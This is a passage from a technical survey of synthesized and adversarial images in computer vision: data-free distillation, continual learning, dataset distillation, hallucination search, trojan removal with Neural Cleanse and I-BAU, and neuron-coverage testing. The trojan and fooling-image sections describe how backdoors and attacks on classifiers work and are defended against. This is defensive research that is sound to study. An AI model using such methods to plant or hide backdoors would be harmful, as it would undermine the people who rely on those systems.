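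Searching near unfamiliar images was hard to get right without the first half of RATIO, adversarial training on familiar images. When the group trained a ResNet-50 with only the earlier method of Hein and colleagues, the search seemed to stop working partway through training. The group had to use a smaller network for CIFAR-10 and gave up on CIFAR-100. RATIO ran without such problems, apparently because the adversarial training stabilized the process.

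RATIO's results were weaker with more classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%, and separation after the search was only 0.55, little better than chance. The choice of photographs also matters. For house numbers, the large photo collection was probably too easy to tell apart from the digits, and RATIO resisted attacks only slightly better than adversarial training.

### Fixed and renewed negatives

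A fixed batch stops teaching once the model can recognize it. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, worked out the mathematics for a model that learns the distribution of its data by telling real examples from noise. Let p_m(x) be the model's probability for x and p_g(x) the probability that the noise source produces x. The model's estimate that x is real is

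D(x) = p_m(x) / (p_m(x) + p_g(x))

Training raises log D on real examples and log(1 − D) on noise. Differentiating both gives

E_data [ (1 − D) ∂ log p_m/∂θ ] − E_noise [ D ∂ log p_m/∂θ ]

If the noise is easy to recognize, D is close to 1 on real data and close to 0 on noise, and both terms nearly vanish. For example, if D is 0.999 on real data and 0.001 on noise, each example has a thousandth of its full weight. The model may still be badly wrong about images that resemble neither the data nor the noise, but nothing in the batch corrects those errors. Goodfellow notes that, for this reason, models often fit the data poorly when the noise is too simple.

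Suppose we copy the model after every step and use the copy as the new noise source. Then p_g equals p_m, D is ½ everywhere, and neither term fades. The gradient becomes half the gradient of the data's log-probability, which for a model defined through S is half of JEM's two-term gradient. So the negatives that continue to affect training are the ones the current model cannot yet distinguish from real data, and these change with every update.

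A later experiment on CLIP shows that renewing the fooling images during training is not sufficient by itself. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, built single images that CLIP matched to many unrelated captions, often more strongly than it matched real photographs. To repair the model, they trained it to match such images to an "off-manifold" label. Every training batch included one random noise image and one fooling image, which an evolutionary search updated at each step to keep up with the changing weights.

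After training, the model rejected noise and the original fooling image. But a new fooling image, evolved from scratch against the retrained model, scored about as high as real photographs do on their own labels. The negatives had changed throughout training, but each batch of about 20 contained only one fooling image, and the search advanced by a single iteration between updates. The search probably followed one weakness and missed the others. By contrast, the successful training on worst-case noise ran 40 gradient steps on half of every batch.

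A fixed batch can still be useful for recognizing images from a known source. Freiberger and colleagues trained a separate network on 60,000 images, half of them fooling images, and it distinguished the two kinds with 99.01% accuracy. All the fooling images came from one search method, so the figure measures how well the detector recognizes that method's traces, much as the network with the 1,001st class learned to recognize the style of pattern networks.

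Even when the search is thorough, the model learns only about the region searched. Hein's group took random noise, multiplied it until the network was 99.9% confident, and then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. Before the network was trained on worst-case noise, nearly all of these images still received more than 95% confidence. Afterward, the share fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 but was still 50.2% on house numbers, even though the search used in training by then turned up almost no confident answers on house numbers.

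## Can these inputs replace real training data?

A synthesized image can also be labeled with the class it was built for. Training on the labeled image is more likely to help a different model (the student) than the model that produced it (the teacher). The student can receive only the class name (a hard label) or the teacher's probabilities for all the classes (a soft label). A soft label might put 80% on "volcano" and 12% on "geyser", so it also shows which classes look alike. Knowledge distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's soft labels, normally on real photographs. Synthesized images would be useful when the photographs are private or too numerous to share.

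### DeepInversion

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepInversion, which builds a training set from a trained classifier alone. The method relies on batch normalization, a common layer in convolutional networks. During training, this layer takes each channel's activations over a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It also stores running averages of the means and variances, so a finished network contains a summary of how strongly real photographs activated its channels.

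The method has five steps:

1. Fill a batch of images with random noise and pick a class for each.
2. Run the batch through the frozen teacher and compute the loss on the chosen classes.
3. Add a smoothness penalty and a penalty for any difference between the batch's channel statistics and the stored ones.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the total, and repeat for thousands of steps.
5. Record the teacher's soft labels for the finished images and train a student to match them.

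Steps 2 to 4 minimize

L(x, y) + R(x) + α Σ_l [ ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖v_l(x) − s_l‖ ]

Here x is the batch, y the chosen classes, L the teacher's loss and R the smoothness penalty, which also discourages extreme pixel values. At layer l, μ_l(x) and v_l(x) are the channel means and variances over the batch, and m_l and s_l are the stored values. Lowering L raises the probability of the chosen class, so the first two terms are ordinary activation maximization with a weak prior, and only the third term is new.

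Yin and colleagues measured what each term adds by distilling a ResNet-34 with 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 into a new ResNet-18.

| Terms in the search | Student's accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Class loss only | 13.6% |
| Class loss and smoothness | 30.0% |
| Class loss, smoothness and layer statistics | 91.4% |
| All of these, plus disagreement with the student | 93.3% |

Matching the layer statistics makes the images usable, adding 61 percentage points here and at least 44 with two other pairs of networks. Matching them probably helps by preventing the unusually strong activations that ordinary feature visualizations cause. The class score was a poor guide to an image's value for training, since the teacher correctly classified sample images from every method, including static that left a student performing little better than random guessing. The group did not test statistics matching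 without the smoothness penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty still contributes.

The method in the last row also rewards images on which the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. The program synthesizes a new batch every 50 training steps, so each batch reflects what the student has yet to learn.

On ImageNet, the teacher was a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy, and the student had the same design but started from random weights. After 250 passes through 140,000 synthesized images, the student reached 73.8%, about 3.5 points below the teacher. This schedule also used mixup, which blends pairs of images. A shorter schedule of 90 passes allows a comparison with other sources of images:

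| Images for distillation | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 215,000 ImageNet photographs | 76.1% |
| 127,000 photographs from COCO, another dataset | 72.3% |
| 140,000 DeepInversion images | 68.0% |
| 215,000 images from the BigGAN generator | 64.0% |

The COCO photographs did better than the synthesized images even though nobody had chosen them to match ImageNet's classes. A developer who can find roughly suitable photographs may therefore not need to synthesize images. Synthesizing 215,000 images also took 2,800 hours of GPU time, though starting the search at half resolution later reduced this to about 260 hours.

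### Old classes from synthesis, new classes from photographs

Yin's group also used synthesized images in place of photographs of old classes when teaching a network new ones, because a network trained only on the new classes quickly forgets the old. When the group added 200 classes of birds to an ImageNet classifier, average accuracy on the two datasets was 67.6%, compared with 69.1% using real ImageNet photographs. But when the old and new classes came from the same dataset, the method did no better than an older one without synthesized images. The group suspected this was because the classes were similar.

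Smith, Hsu and colleagues (*Always Be Dreaming*, 2021) found a more specific cause. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 equal groups, called tasks, and trained a network on one task after another. During each task, the network saw photographs of only the current classes, plus synthetic images of earlier classes. These images came from a generator trained using a frozen copy of the network. At the end, the network had to classify photographs from all 100 classes without being told which task each photograph came from.

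During training, every synthesized image shows an old class and every photograph shows a new one, so the network can distinguish old classes from new ones by detecting traces of synthesis. In the final test, the old classes also appear as photographs, and the network misclassifies them as new.

To check whether this was happening, Smith and colleagues compared average activations in the last layer before the class scores:

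MID(a, b) = ‖ (μ_a − μ_b) / σ_a ‖

MID stands for mean image distance. μ_a and μ_b are the average activations for two sets of images, and σ_a is the standard deviation of each unit over set a. As an invented example, suppose one unit responds to the shapes of the old classes and another to traces of synthesis, both with a standard deviation of 1. If photographs of old classes average (2, 0), photographs of new classes average (0, 0), and synthesized images of old classes average (2, 5), then the photographs of old classes are 2 away from the photographs of new classes and 5 away from the synthesized images of their own classes.

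The real network showed this pattern. After the second of ten tasks, photographs from the first task were much closer to photographs from the second than to synthesized images of their own classes. The table gives the final accuracies.

| Training | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together, real photographs | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Photographs of the new classes only | 16.4% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
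| DeepInversion | 18.8% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Smith and colleagues' method | 43.9% | 33.7% | 20.0% |

A network that assigned every image to a class from the last task could score at most 20%, 10% and 5%. DeepInversion's results are close to these limits, so training on the synthesized images preserved almost no knowledge of the earlier tasks. Accuracy alone cannot identify the cause, because a network trained without any old images did about as badly. The distance measurements and the remedy's success are better evidence. The remedy used the same synthesis procedure and changed only how the network trained on the images, and it gained up to 25.1 percentage points over DeepInversion.

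The remedy uses three losses. The first, for learning new features, compares the new classes only with one another. Their images are all photographs, so detecting synthetic images cannot reduce this loss. The second keeps the last layer's activations close to those of the frozen copy, with more weight on activations that matter for the old class scores. The third compares all classes, old and new, but adjusts only the weights that produce the class scores, so it cannot cause earlier layers to detect synthetic images. In the ten-task experiment, replacing the first loss with an ordinary one over all classes cut accuracy from 33.7% to 16.5%.

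Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *R-DFCIL* that methods designed for photographs can fail on synthesized images. They took two established methods that store some old photographs and replaced those photographs with synthesized images. Accuracy after 11 tasks fell from 53.2% to 25.5% for one method and from 52.5% to 33.6% for the other. Their own method also separates feature learning from the choice between old and new classes, and it reached 30.8% after 20 tasks, compared with 22.3% when they reran Smith's. They also noticed that a synthesized image of a fish may contain many features of a bird, which blurs the boundaries among the old classes.

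### Breaking the link between source and label

The same shortcut can arise whenever an image's source helps to predict its label. If s records whether an image is synthesized and y is its label, the condition is

P(y | s) ≠ P(y)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and a developer adds 1,000 synthesized images of dogs. Dogs now make up half of the photographs but all of the synthesized images. Adding 1,000 synthesized cats would make the share half in both groups. A model will probably learn to distinguish the two sources, since even a simple classifier can separate visualizations from photographs almost perfectly. In the extreme case, fooling images get their own class, and the source completely determines the label.

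One remedy is therefore to balance the sources, and another is to use them at different times. *From Fake to Real* (2023) addresses imbalanced datasets, such as one in which most of the smiling people are men. Filling the gap with generated images of smiling women makes a classifier sensitive to whether an image is generated or real. The proposed method trains the classifier first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the photographs, so all the images in each stage come from the same source.

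*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) describes a similar failure in image captioning. A captioning model whose training data included edited images to balance the groups tended to predict "woman" for edited test images. Models trained only on synthetic images, with artifacts spread equally across the groups, gave much more consistent answers.

Balancing the data removes the shortcut, but the artifacts can still lower accuracy. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) reports that adding any amount of generator artifacts to real photographs of aircraft lowered the accuracy of models trained on them. On ImageNet, whose classes are broader, accuracy did not fall much until the artifacts were fairly strong. Balancing is impossible in Smith's setting because no photographs of the old classes remain, so the remedy had to change the loss.

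### Separate statistics for altered images

Mixing photographs with synthesized images also disturbs batch normalization. If a channel averages 0 on photographs and 4 on synthesized images, an equal mixture averages 2. The layer subtracts 2 from both, so neither group is centred on zero.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem for adversarial examples with a method called AdvProp. The network uses one set of batch-normalization layers for clean photographs and an auxiliary set for adversarial examples, while all its other weights are the same for both. At each training step, the program makes an adversarial copy of every photograph in the batch, adds the losses on the two versions and updates the weights. After training, it discards the auxiliary layers.

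Training a ResNet-50 on a mixture of photographs and adversarial examples lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.7% to 73.5%, while AdvProp, which normalizes the two kinds of image separately, raised it to 77.1%. For the larger EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, and from 37.7% to 44.7% on a collection of unusually difficult photographs. The adversarial examples therefore contained useful information that the ResNet could not exploit when they shared normalization statistics with the photographs.

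The separation mattered less in larger networks. Switching from the main to the auxiliary layers lowered accuracy on the same photographs by 3.4 points in EfficientNet-B0, compared with 1.9 points in B7. Ordinary mixing, without separate statistics, even helped B7, which reached 85.1%. Xie's group also tried training on adversarial examples first and clean photographs afterwards, which improved B7 by 0.3 points but made the smaller B3 slightly less accurate than ordinary training did.

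AdvProp might not prevent the shortcut that Smith and colleagues found. Each adversarial example has the same label as its photograph, so in AdvProp's training data, whether an image is adversarial or real never predicts its label. If all the old classes were synthetic and all the new ones real, separate statistics would remove some of the difference between the classes as well as some of the difference between the sources. The statistics for photographs would also come only from the new classes. AdvProp also requires a lot of computation, because every photograph needs its own attack. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aims to reduce this computation.

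### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Adversarial examples can teach a network something even when their labels look wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) picked a target class for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A typical result looks to a person like a normal picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels.

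| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The visible content is nearly useless for predicting the label when targets are random, and misleading when they are fixed. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns to recognize dogs by their visible features will classify dogs in the test set as cats. Yet networks trained with fixed targets classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The small alterations must therefore contain patterns that also distinguish the classes in unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because they help to predict the label but a small change to the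 image can reverse them.

One objection is that a search for "cat" might also add traces of visible cat features. Goh (2019) found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy with random targets. It explains the accuracy with fixed targets less convincingly, because the visible features of the original class are much stronger and point to the wrong answer.

However, not all adversarial examples contain useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that did not fool other networks and found that a network could not learn to classify normal images from them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results and called the uninformative kind "adversarial bugs". They detect these bugs by showing the original and altered images to four more networks of the same design, trained from different random weights. If these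 networks' answers hardly change, the alteration probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

The slight crops, rotations and colour changes common in training also affect the two kinds differently. After these changes, ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images made to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time, and the network usually gave the correct label instead.

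Checking whether independently trained networks agree on a strange image therefore looks like a useful way to screen it before training on it. DeepInversion's ImageNet images would do well on this test. Four networks not used in the search recognized 80% to 94% of them, compared with 7% to 28% of images made without the layer statistics.

Ilyas and colleagues started with photographs and changed them only slightly, so their experiment does not show that images synthesized from noise contain the same signal. When Yin's group started from noise and optimized the class loss, the student reached just 13.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with soft labels. The comparison is loose because the networks and training procedures differed, but it suggests that an image must have some of the statistics of real photographs for a student to learn much from it.

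Synthesized images that train a student to classify well may still leave it vulnerable to attack. Ilyas and colleagues ran another search that altered a randomly chosen photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer matched those of a second photograph, then gave it the second photograph's label. A student trained on images synthesized from an ordinary network classified well but had almost no resistance to attack, while one trained on images from an adversarially trained network had some. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the student's accuracy was only 2.0% under an attack that could change each pixel by 8 of 255 levels, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

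### Dataset distillation and the role of soft labels

The goal of dataset distillation is to compress a large training set into a few images per class. SRe²L, an influential method from 2023, uses nearly the same search as DeepInversion. According to *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026), SRe²L trains a teacher model on the full dataset, synthesizes images that match the teacher's classes and batch-normalization statistics, and labels them with the teacher's probabilities.

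Recent tests suggest that most of its success comes from the labels. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared synthesized images with randomly chosen ImageNet photographs under three kinds of label. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 100 images per class. RDED, another distillation method, assembles its images from patches of real photographs.

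| Training images | Hard labels | One soft label per image | New soft label for each altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe²L | 14.9% | 37.3% | 61.4% |
| Random photographs | 40.9% | 55.7% | 62.9% |
| RDED | 44.4% | 44.9% | 58.6% |

With hard labels, the synthesized images were far worse than random photographs. The gap nearly closed when the teacher labelled every cropped or blended copy that the student saw. Training on the full dataset with the same amount of computation gave 65.9% accuracy, so better images could have added little. With only ten images per class and the most extensive labelling, SRe²L slightly outperformed random photographs, 30.9% to 28.8%.

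DeepInversion also used soft labels, so they must account for some of its success. But its CIFAR-10 students all learned from the same teacher's labels, and their accuracy was 30% with some images and 91% with others. Dey and colleagues likewise caution that their finding does not extend to arbitrary inputs such as random noise. Soft labels seem to compensate for mediocre images as long as the teacher's outputs for those images are informative.

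In *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that SRe²L's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 1.1% without the teacher's labels. For two other methods, which start from photographs and gradually alter them, the teacher's labels helped early on but later helped little and sometimes did harm.

Their explanation is that a teacher becomes unreliable as images move away from its training data. Suppose a teacher separates two classes by one measurement, which averages 0 for one class and 4 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 2, and the teacher is right 97.7% of the time. If synthesis adds 1.5 to every image's measurement, the best boundary moves to 3.5. The teacher still uses 2, so its accuracy falls to about 85%.

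Shang's group uses patches of real images instead of inverting a model. Its method condenses several selected patches into each new image while preserving the features that a set of networks extracts from them. A ResNet-18 trained on ten such images per class reached 48.7% on ImageNet, and making the images took 80 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The schedule evidently allowed more training than in Dey's tests, where a model trained on the full dataset at the ten-image budget reached only 41.9%.

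*Hard Labels In!* (2025) points out another weakness of matching batch-normalization statistics. The stored values summarize the whole dataset, so a batch can match them without covering the variety within each class, and the search tends to produce images that are too similar. RDED avoids the search, but *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) groups it with SRe²L because a trained model still selects the patches and labels the results.

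### Compressing models without their data

Synthesized images are a better substitute for real data when the student network has already learned most of what it needs. Yin and colleagues removed 20% of the filters from a ResNet-50, which reduced its accuracy from 76.1% to 16.6%. Further training on synthesized images restored it to 73.3%, close to the 74.9% reached with ImageNet photographs. When they removed half the filters, accuracy after further training was 60.7% with synthesized images and 69.8% with photographs, so the gap was wider when the network had more to relearn.

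Researchers still use the method this way. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) repairs pruned networks with 1,024 DeepInversion images and finds their "dream-like" textures good enough for the purpose. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) adapts inversion to vision transformers, partly so that developers can store a model's weights at lower precision without needing the original data. It aims to use less computing time than existing methods, which can take several hours on a high-end GPU to produce a few hundred images.

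*PRISM* (2025) instead generates the images with a diffusion model and outperforms earlier data-free methods on subsets of ImageNet. Such a model has learned from real photographs, so "data-free" here means only that the developer doesn't need the teacher's training data.

Developers who still have real photographs may gain less from synthetic images. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports limited benefits from adding diffusion-generated images to real training data. The classifiers recognized the synthetic images more reliably than comparable real ones, so the added images may have been too easy to improve training much.

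## Does training on the failures they expose repair the model?

When a search produces a picture that a model misclassifies but people can still name, a developer can add it to the training data with the label people give it. The model's answer contradicts this label, so the loss is high and training changes the weights, usually enough for the model to classify that picture correctly. To count as a repair, the change must also make the model classify other inputs that exploit the same weakness correctly, without reducing accuracy much elsewhere. Adding ordinary data may also improve the model, so a fair test compares training on the synthesized failures with training on an equal number of extra ordinary examples.

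### Five pairs of similar classes

Casper and colleagues tried this with their feature-level adversaries, which are images they altered through a generator's internal state. They chose five pairs of similar classes, such as alligators and crocodiles, and built datasets of 1,024 images split equally between the two classes. Half of the images had an adversarial alteration, so the network could not learn to answer from the presence of a patch alone. This avoids the shortcut that Smith and colleagues found when all the old classes were synthetic and all the new ones were real. Casper's team then trained the network on the images as a two-way classifier.

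It repeated the experiment for three kinds of attack: pasted patches; region attacks, which overwrite one area of the generator's internal state; and channel attacks, which overwrite a quarter of that state's channels across the whole picture. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network gained.

| Pair of classes | Channel | Region | Patch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark, grey whale | 49 | 29 | 38 | 39 |
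| Alligator, crocodile | 13 | 29 | 60 | 34 |
| Lion, tiger | 29 | 28 | 63 | 40 |
| Frying pan, wok | 32 | 39 | 68 | 47 |
| Scuba diver, snorkel | 42 | 36 | 69 | 49 |
| Mean | 33 | 32 | 60 | 42 |

These gains are large but hard to interpret, because Casper and colleagues report only the differences in accuracy. A gain of 69 points means that the network started at 31% or lower, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. If half of the test images were unaltered, as in the training data, the network must have misclassified at least 38% of the unaltered images. That seems high for a two-class task, so the gains may have been measured mainly on altered images.

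Casper's team does not mention a separate test set, a comparison with extra photographs, or a new attack optimized against the retrained network. More pictures of alligators and crocodiles might have helped the network tell them apart even without patches. The missing attack matters more, because retraining did not prevent new attacks in earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues. Their fifteen classifiers of digits learned to recognize old fooling images almost perfectly, yet an evolutionary algorithm found new ones just as easily. Casper's experiment shows that a network can learn the right answers for one batch of feature-level adversaries, but not that the next batch would be harder to make.

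Making new batches throughout training would also be slow. Casper and colleagues say that attacks take longer to optimize, succeed less often and need more screening when they must work on many photographs, survive transformations and look like something else. They think this could limit large-scale adversarial training.

### Using synthesized images to find real photographs

A developer can also use a synthesized failure as a search query and train on the real photographs it turns up. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, did this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. These models sometimes answer "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard, an error known as object hallucination. For each object, the method works as follows:

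1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause the error, without mentioning the object.
2. A diffusion model turns each description into an image, and a gradient search adjusts the image until the vision-language model reports the object.
3. For each of the 50 resulting images, the program retrieves the 20 most similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web.
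4. It keeps the pictures in which a separate object detector finds no trace of the object but the vision-language model still answers "yes".
5. For each of these, it retrieves 50 more similar pictures, filters them in the same way, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest into clusters.

The search in step 2 minimizes

−log p("yes" | q(C)) − log(1 − d(q(C)))

Here C is the list of numbers through which the description steers the diffusion model, and q(C) is the image it produces. The vision-language model answers "yes" with probability p, and d is the detector's confidence that the object is present. The first term is activation maximization on a single output, with the diffusion model as the prior. The second term keeps the search from drawing the object itself. With invented numbers, a picture of a leopard might have p = 0.99 and d = 0.9, for a total of about 2.3. A picture of spotted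 beads with p = 0.9 and d = 0.05 has a total of about 0.16, which is the better result because the search minimizes the total.

Retrieval avoids the problem of artifacts, because every failure in the final set is a picture that someone put on the web. A cluster of failures also shows that the error is systematic. Augustin and colleagues applied the method to 380 kinds of object and three models, and found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. These totals include images from a simpler version that retrieves pictures directly from the written descriptions. For PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, searching with the descriptions found 99,300 images, and searching with the optimized pictures found 221,700.

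The descriptions mostly led to understandable confusions, such as natural waterfalls mistaken for a "dam". The optimized pictures also led to stranger errors, with cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet mistaken for a "dam" and real photographs of beads for a "leopard". To check the detector, Augustin and colleagues looked at ten of PaliGemma's images for each object. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

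They then fine-tuned PaliGemma on both kinds of retrieved image, with 200 failures per object labelled "no" and 400 images containing the object labelled "yes". They held out one cluster per object for testing. They had also built a harder benchmark, DASH-B, from images that fooled two other models and that two people had checked.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "no" on held-out clusters | 0% | 57.6% |
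| DASH-B | 56.4% | 68.0% |
| AMBER, questions about whether objects exist | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| R-Bench, another hallucination test | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| POPE, an older hallucination test | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| General questions about images, two datasets | 70.4% | 69.5% |
| Captioning score, two datasets | 101.0 | 99.2 |

The held-out clusters suggest that the training reached beyond the images in the training set. But the 0% results from the method, which keeps only images that the original model gets wrong, and almost any change to the model would look like progress on those images. Some of the errors also depended on the question's wording. When asked "Is [object] in the image?", which PaliGemma had learned to answer in its original training, the unmodified model answered "yes" for only 28% of the images found through optimized pictures. Fine-tuning may partly have extended this ability to a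 new phrasing.

Gains on tests from other groups were much smaller, and the gain on DASH-B is uncertain. The paper gives two figures for how often the original model recognized objects that were present on that benchmark, 86.4% and 97.7%. The table above uses the lower one. With the higher one, overall accuracy rose by only 6 points, and recognition of objects that were present fell to 90.0%. With either figure, the share of correct "no" answers rose from 26.4% to 45.9%.

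The ordinary pictures in the training set also had a large effect. Augustin's team first retrieved all the positive examples from the web, and accuracy on the held-out clusters reached 77.7%. However, the share of objects the model recognized in Objects365, a dataset of cluttered scenes, fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. The team suspected that the retrieved pictures showed their objects too prominently. Using Objects365's training photographs for those classes raised recognition to 73.0% but reduced accuracy on the held-out clusters to the 57.6% in the table.

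The team did not report results for a model fine-tuned on ordinary photographs alone, or for one fine-tuned on the failures found using the written descriptions. The optimized images clearly helped to find failures, but it is unclear how much they contributed to the repair. The team also did not rerun the search on the fine-tuned model.

### Removing a trojan with its reconstructed trigger

Trojans are an easier case for repair because the fault is a single strong association. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. The defender needs some clean images but doesn't need to know whether the network has a trojan, or which class it leads to. For each class k, the program solves

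min over v of E_x [ L(θ, x + v, k) ] + λ‖v‖₁

where x is a clean image, v is the candidate trigger and ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of its pixel changes. The first term is low when adding v makes the network assign every image to class k. The second keeps the change small.

Some v exists for every class, since most networks will classify a photograph as "frog" if a picture of a frog covers it. If a trigger has been planted, a much smaller change is enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine of ten classes need a total change of 60 to 90, while "frog" needs only 12. The program flags "frog" as the target of a trojan and takes the v for that class as the trigger.

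*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes a repair in which the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images and retrains the network on them with their true labels. The defender knows the correct labels because the images started as labelled photographs, as in adversarial training. If researchers planted the trojan themselves, they can compare how often the real trigger succeeds before and after the repair. This is a better test than reusing the reconstruction, which the network was just trained to ignore.

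The method depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the method fails on some local triggers because the reconstructions are scattered and much too large. The computation required also grows in proportion to the number of classes, since each needs its own search. ImageNet needs 1,000 searches, most of them for triggers that do not exist. Neural Cleanse and TABOR, the similar method in the trojan benchmark, also assume that the trigger occupies a small area, according to *Narcissus* (2022). A style trojan that changes the texture of the whole image violates this assumption.

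A later method, I-BAU, alternates between synthesizing a trigger and unlearning it for several rounds. This resembles adversarial training, because each search works against the current weights and may find what the previous round missed. *Narcissus* describes I-BAU as the state of the art at the time across different attacks and datasets. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) relates such methods to the tendency of networks to lose old abilities as they learn new ones.

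Even if a trojan were removed perfectly, the network would keep its natural weaknesses, and the TrojAI evaluators found that clean and trojaned networks were about equally vulnerable through these. A network whose trojan has been removed may therefore still not be very safe, since it is only about as safe as a clean one.

### Activating neurons that ordinary tests leave idle

Software testers try to run every line of a program at least once, because a line that never runs may hide a bug. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this principle to neural networks by aiming for high neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. Ordinary test data can leave many neurons inactive. At an activation threshold of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, all 10,000 MNIST test digits together activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three classifiers.

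The tool needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It starts from a photograph that they all assign to class c, picks one network j at random, and follows the gradient to maximize

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. The first two terms make network j disagree with the others, and the third is activation maximization on neuron n. Constraints limit the changes allowed, for example to making the picture lighter or darker, or to adding small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. With only lighting changes allowed, 2,000 ImageNet photographs produced at least 1,969 disagreements for each of three networks.

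When networks disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. DeepXplore uses the majority answer as the correct label, so it needs no human labeller, but the label is wrong whenever most of the networks make the same mistake. This risk is greatest for errors that come from shared training data.

DeepXplore added 100 of its synthesized inputs to the 60,000 MNIST training digits and retrained three small networks for five passes through the data. For comparison, it added 100 randomly selected inputs or 100 adversarial examples instead. The synthesized inputs improved average accuracy by 1% to 3% more than either alternative.

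This is one of the few experiments with an ordinary-data baseline, but the size of the gain is puzzling. Elsewhere in the paper, the three networks have test accuracies of 98.3% to 99.0%, so they could improve by less than two points. The gain must therefore come from less fully trained networks or from a different test. Three networks that classify digits are also a narrow basis for a general claim. The experiment had no version without the coverage term, so the gain may come entirely from the disagreements.

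Another experiment used the inputs to repair the data instead of the weights. The researchers labelled 30% of the 9s in a copy of MNIST as 1s and trained a network on it. They then generated images that this network classified as 1 and a clean network classified as 9, and looked for the training images most similar to them. This search found 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. The method required a network trained on clean data, which a developer with mislabelled data might not have.

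### Does neuron coverage track defects?

The coverage term in DeepXplore had little effect on coverage. In three trials on MNIST, switching it on raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by about a tenth. The researchers argued that the remaining inputs were more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its starting image, so a higher score may only mean that the search changed the images more.

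Another reason to doubt the comparison with lines of code is that an error can depend on a combination of neurons. Suppose a network makes an error only when neurons A and B are both active. If one test activates only A and another activates only B, coverage of the two neurons is 100%, but neither test triggers the error. The bee with the traffic light was a failure of this kind, since the classifier's error depended on the combination. A search can also raise coverage by activating an idle neuron with a meaningless texture. Dola and colleagues found that invalid tests can raise coverage considerably.

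Later studies mostly confirmed these doubts. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the errors found by high-coverage testing to the adversarial search that usually accompanies it. Adversarial examples turned up throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, so a search for errors would find them with or without a coverage target. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that aiming for higher coverage made test suites detect fewer defects, look less natural and favour some wrong answers over others.

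Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-based retraining with ordinary adversarial training in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated the work and confirmed their finding that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. The two kinds of method alter images in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage.

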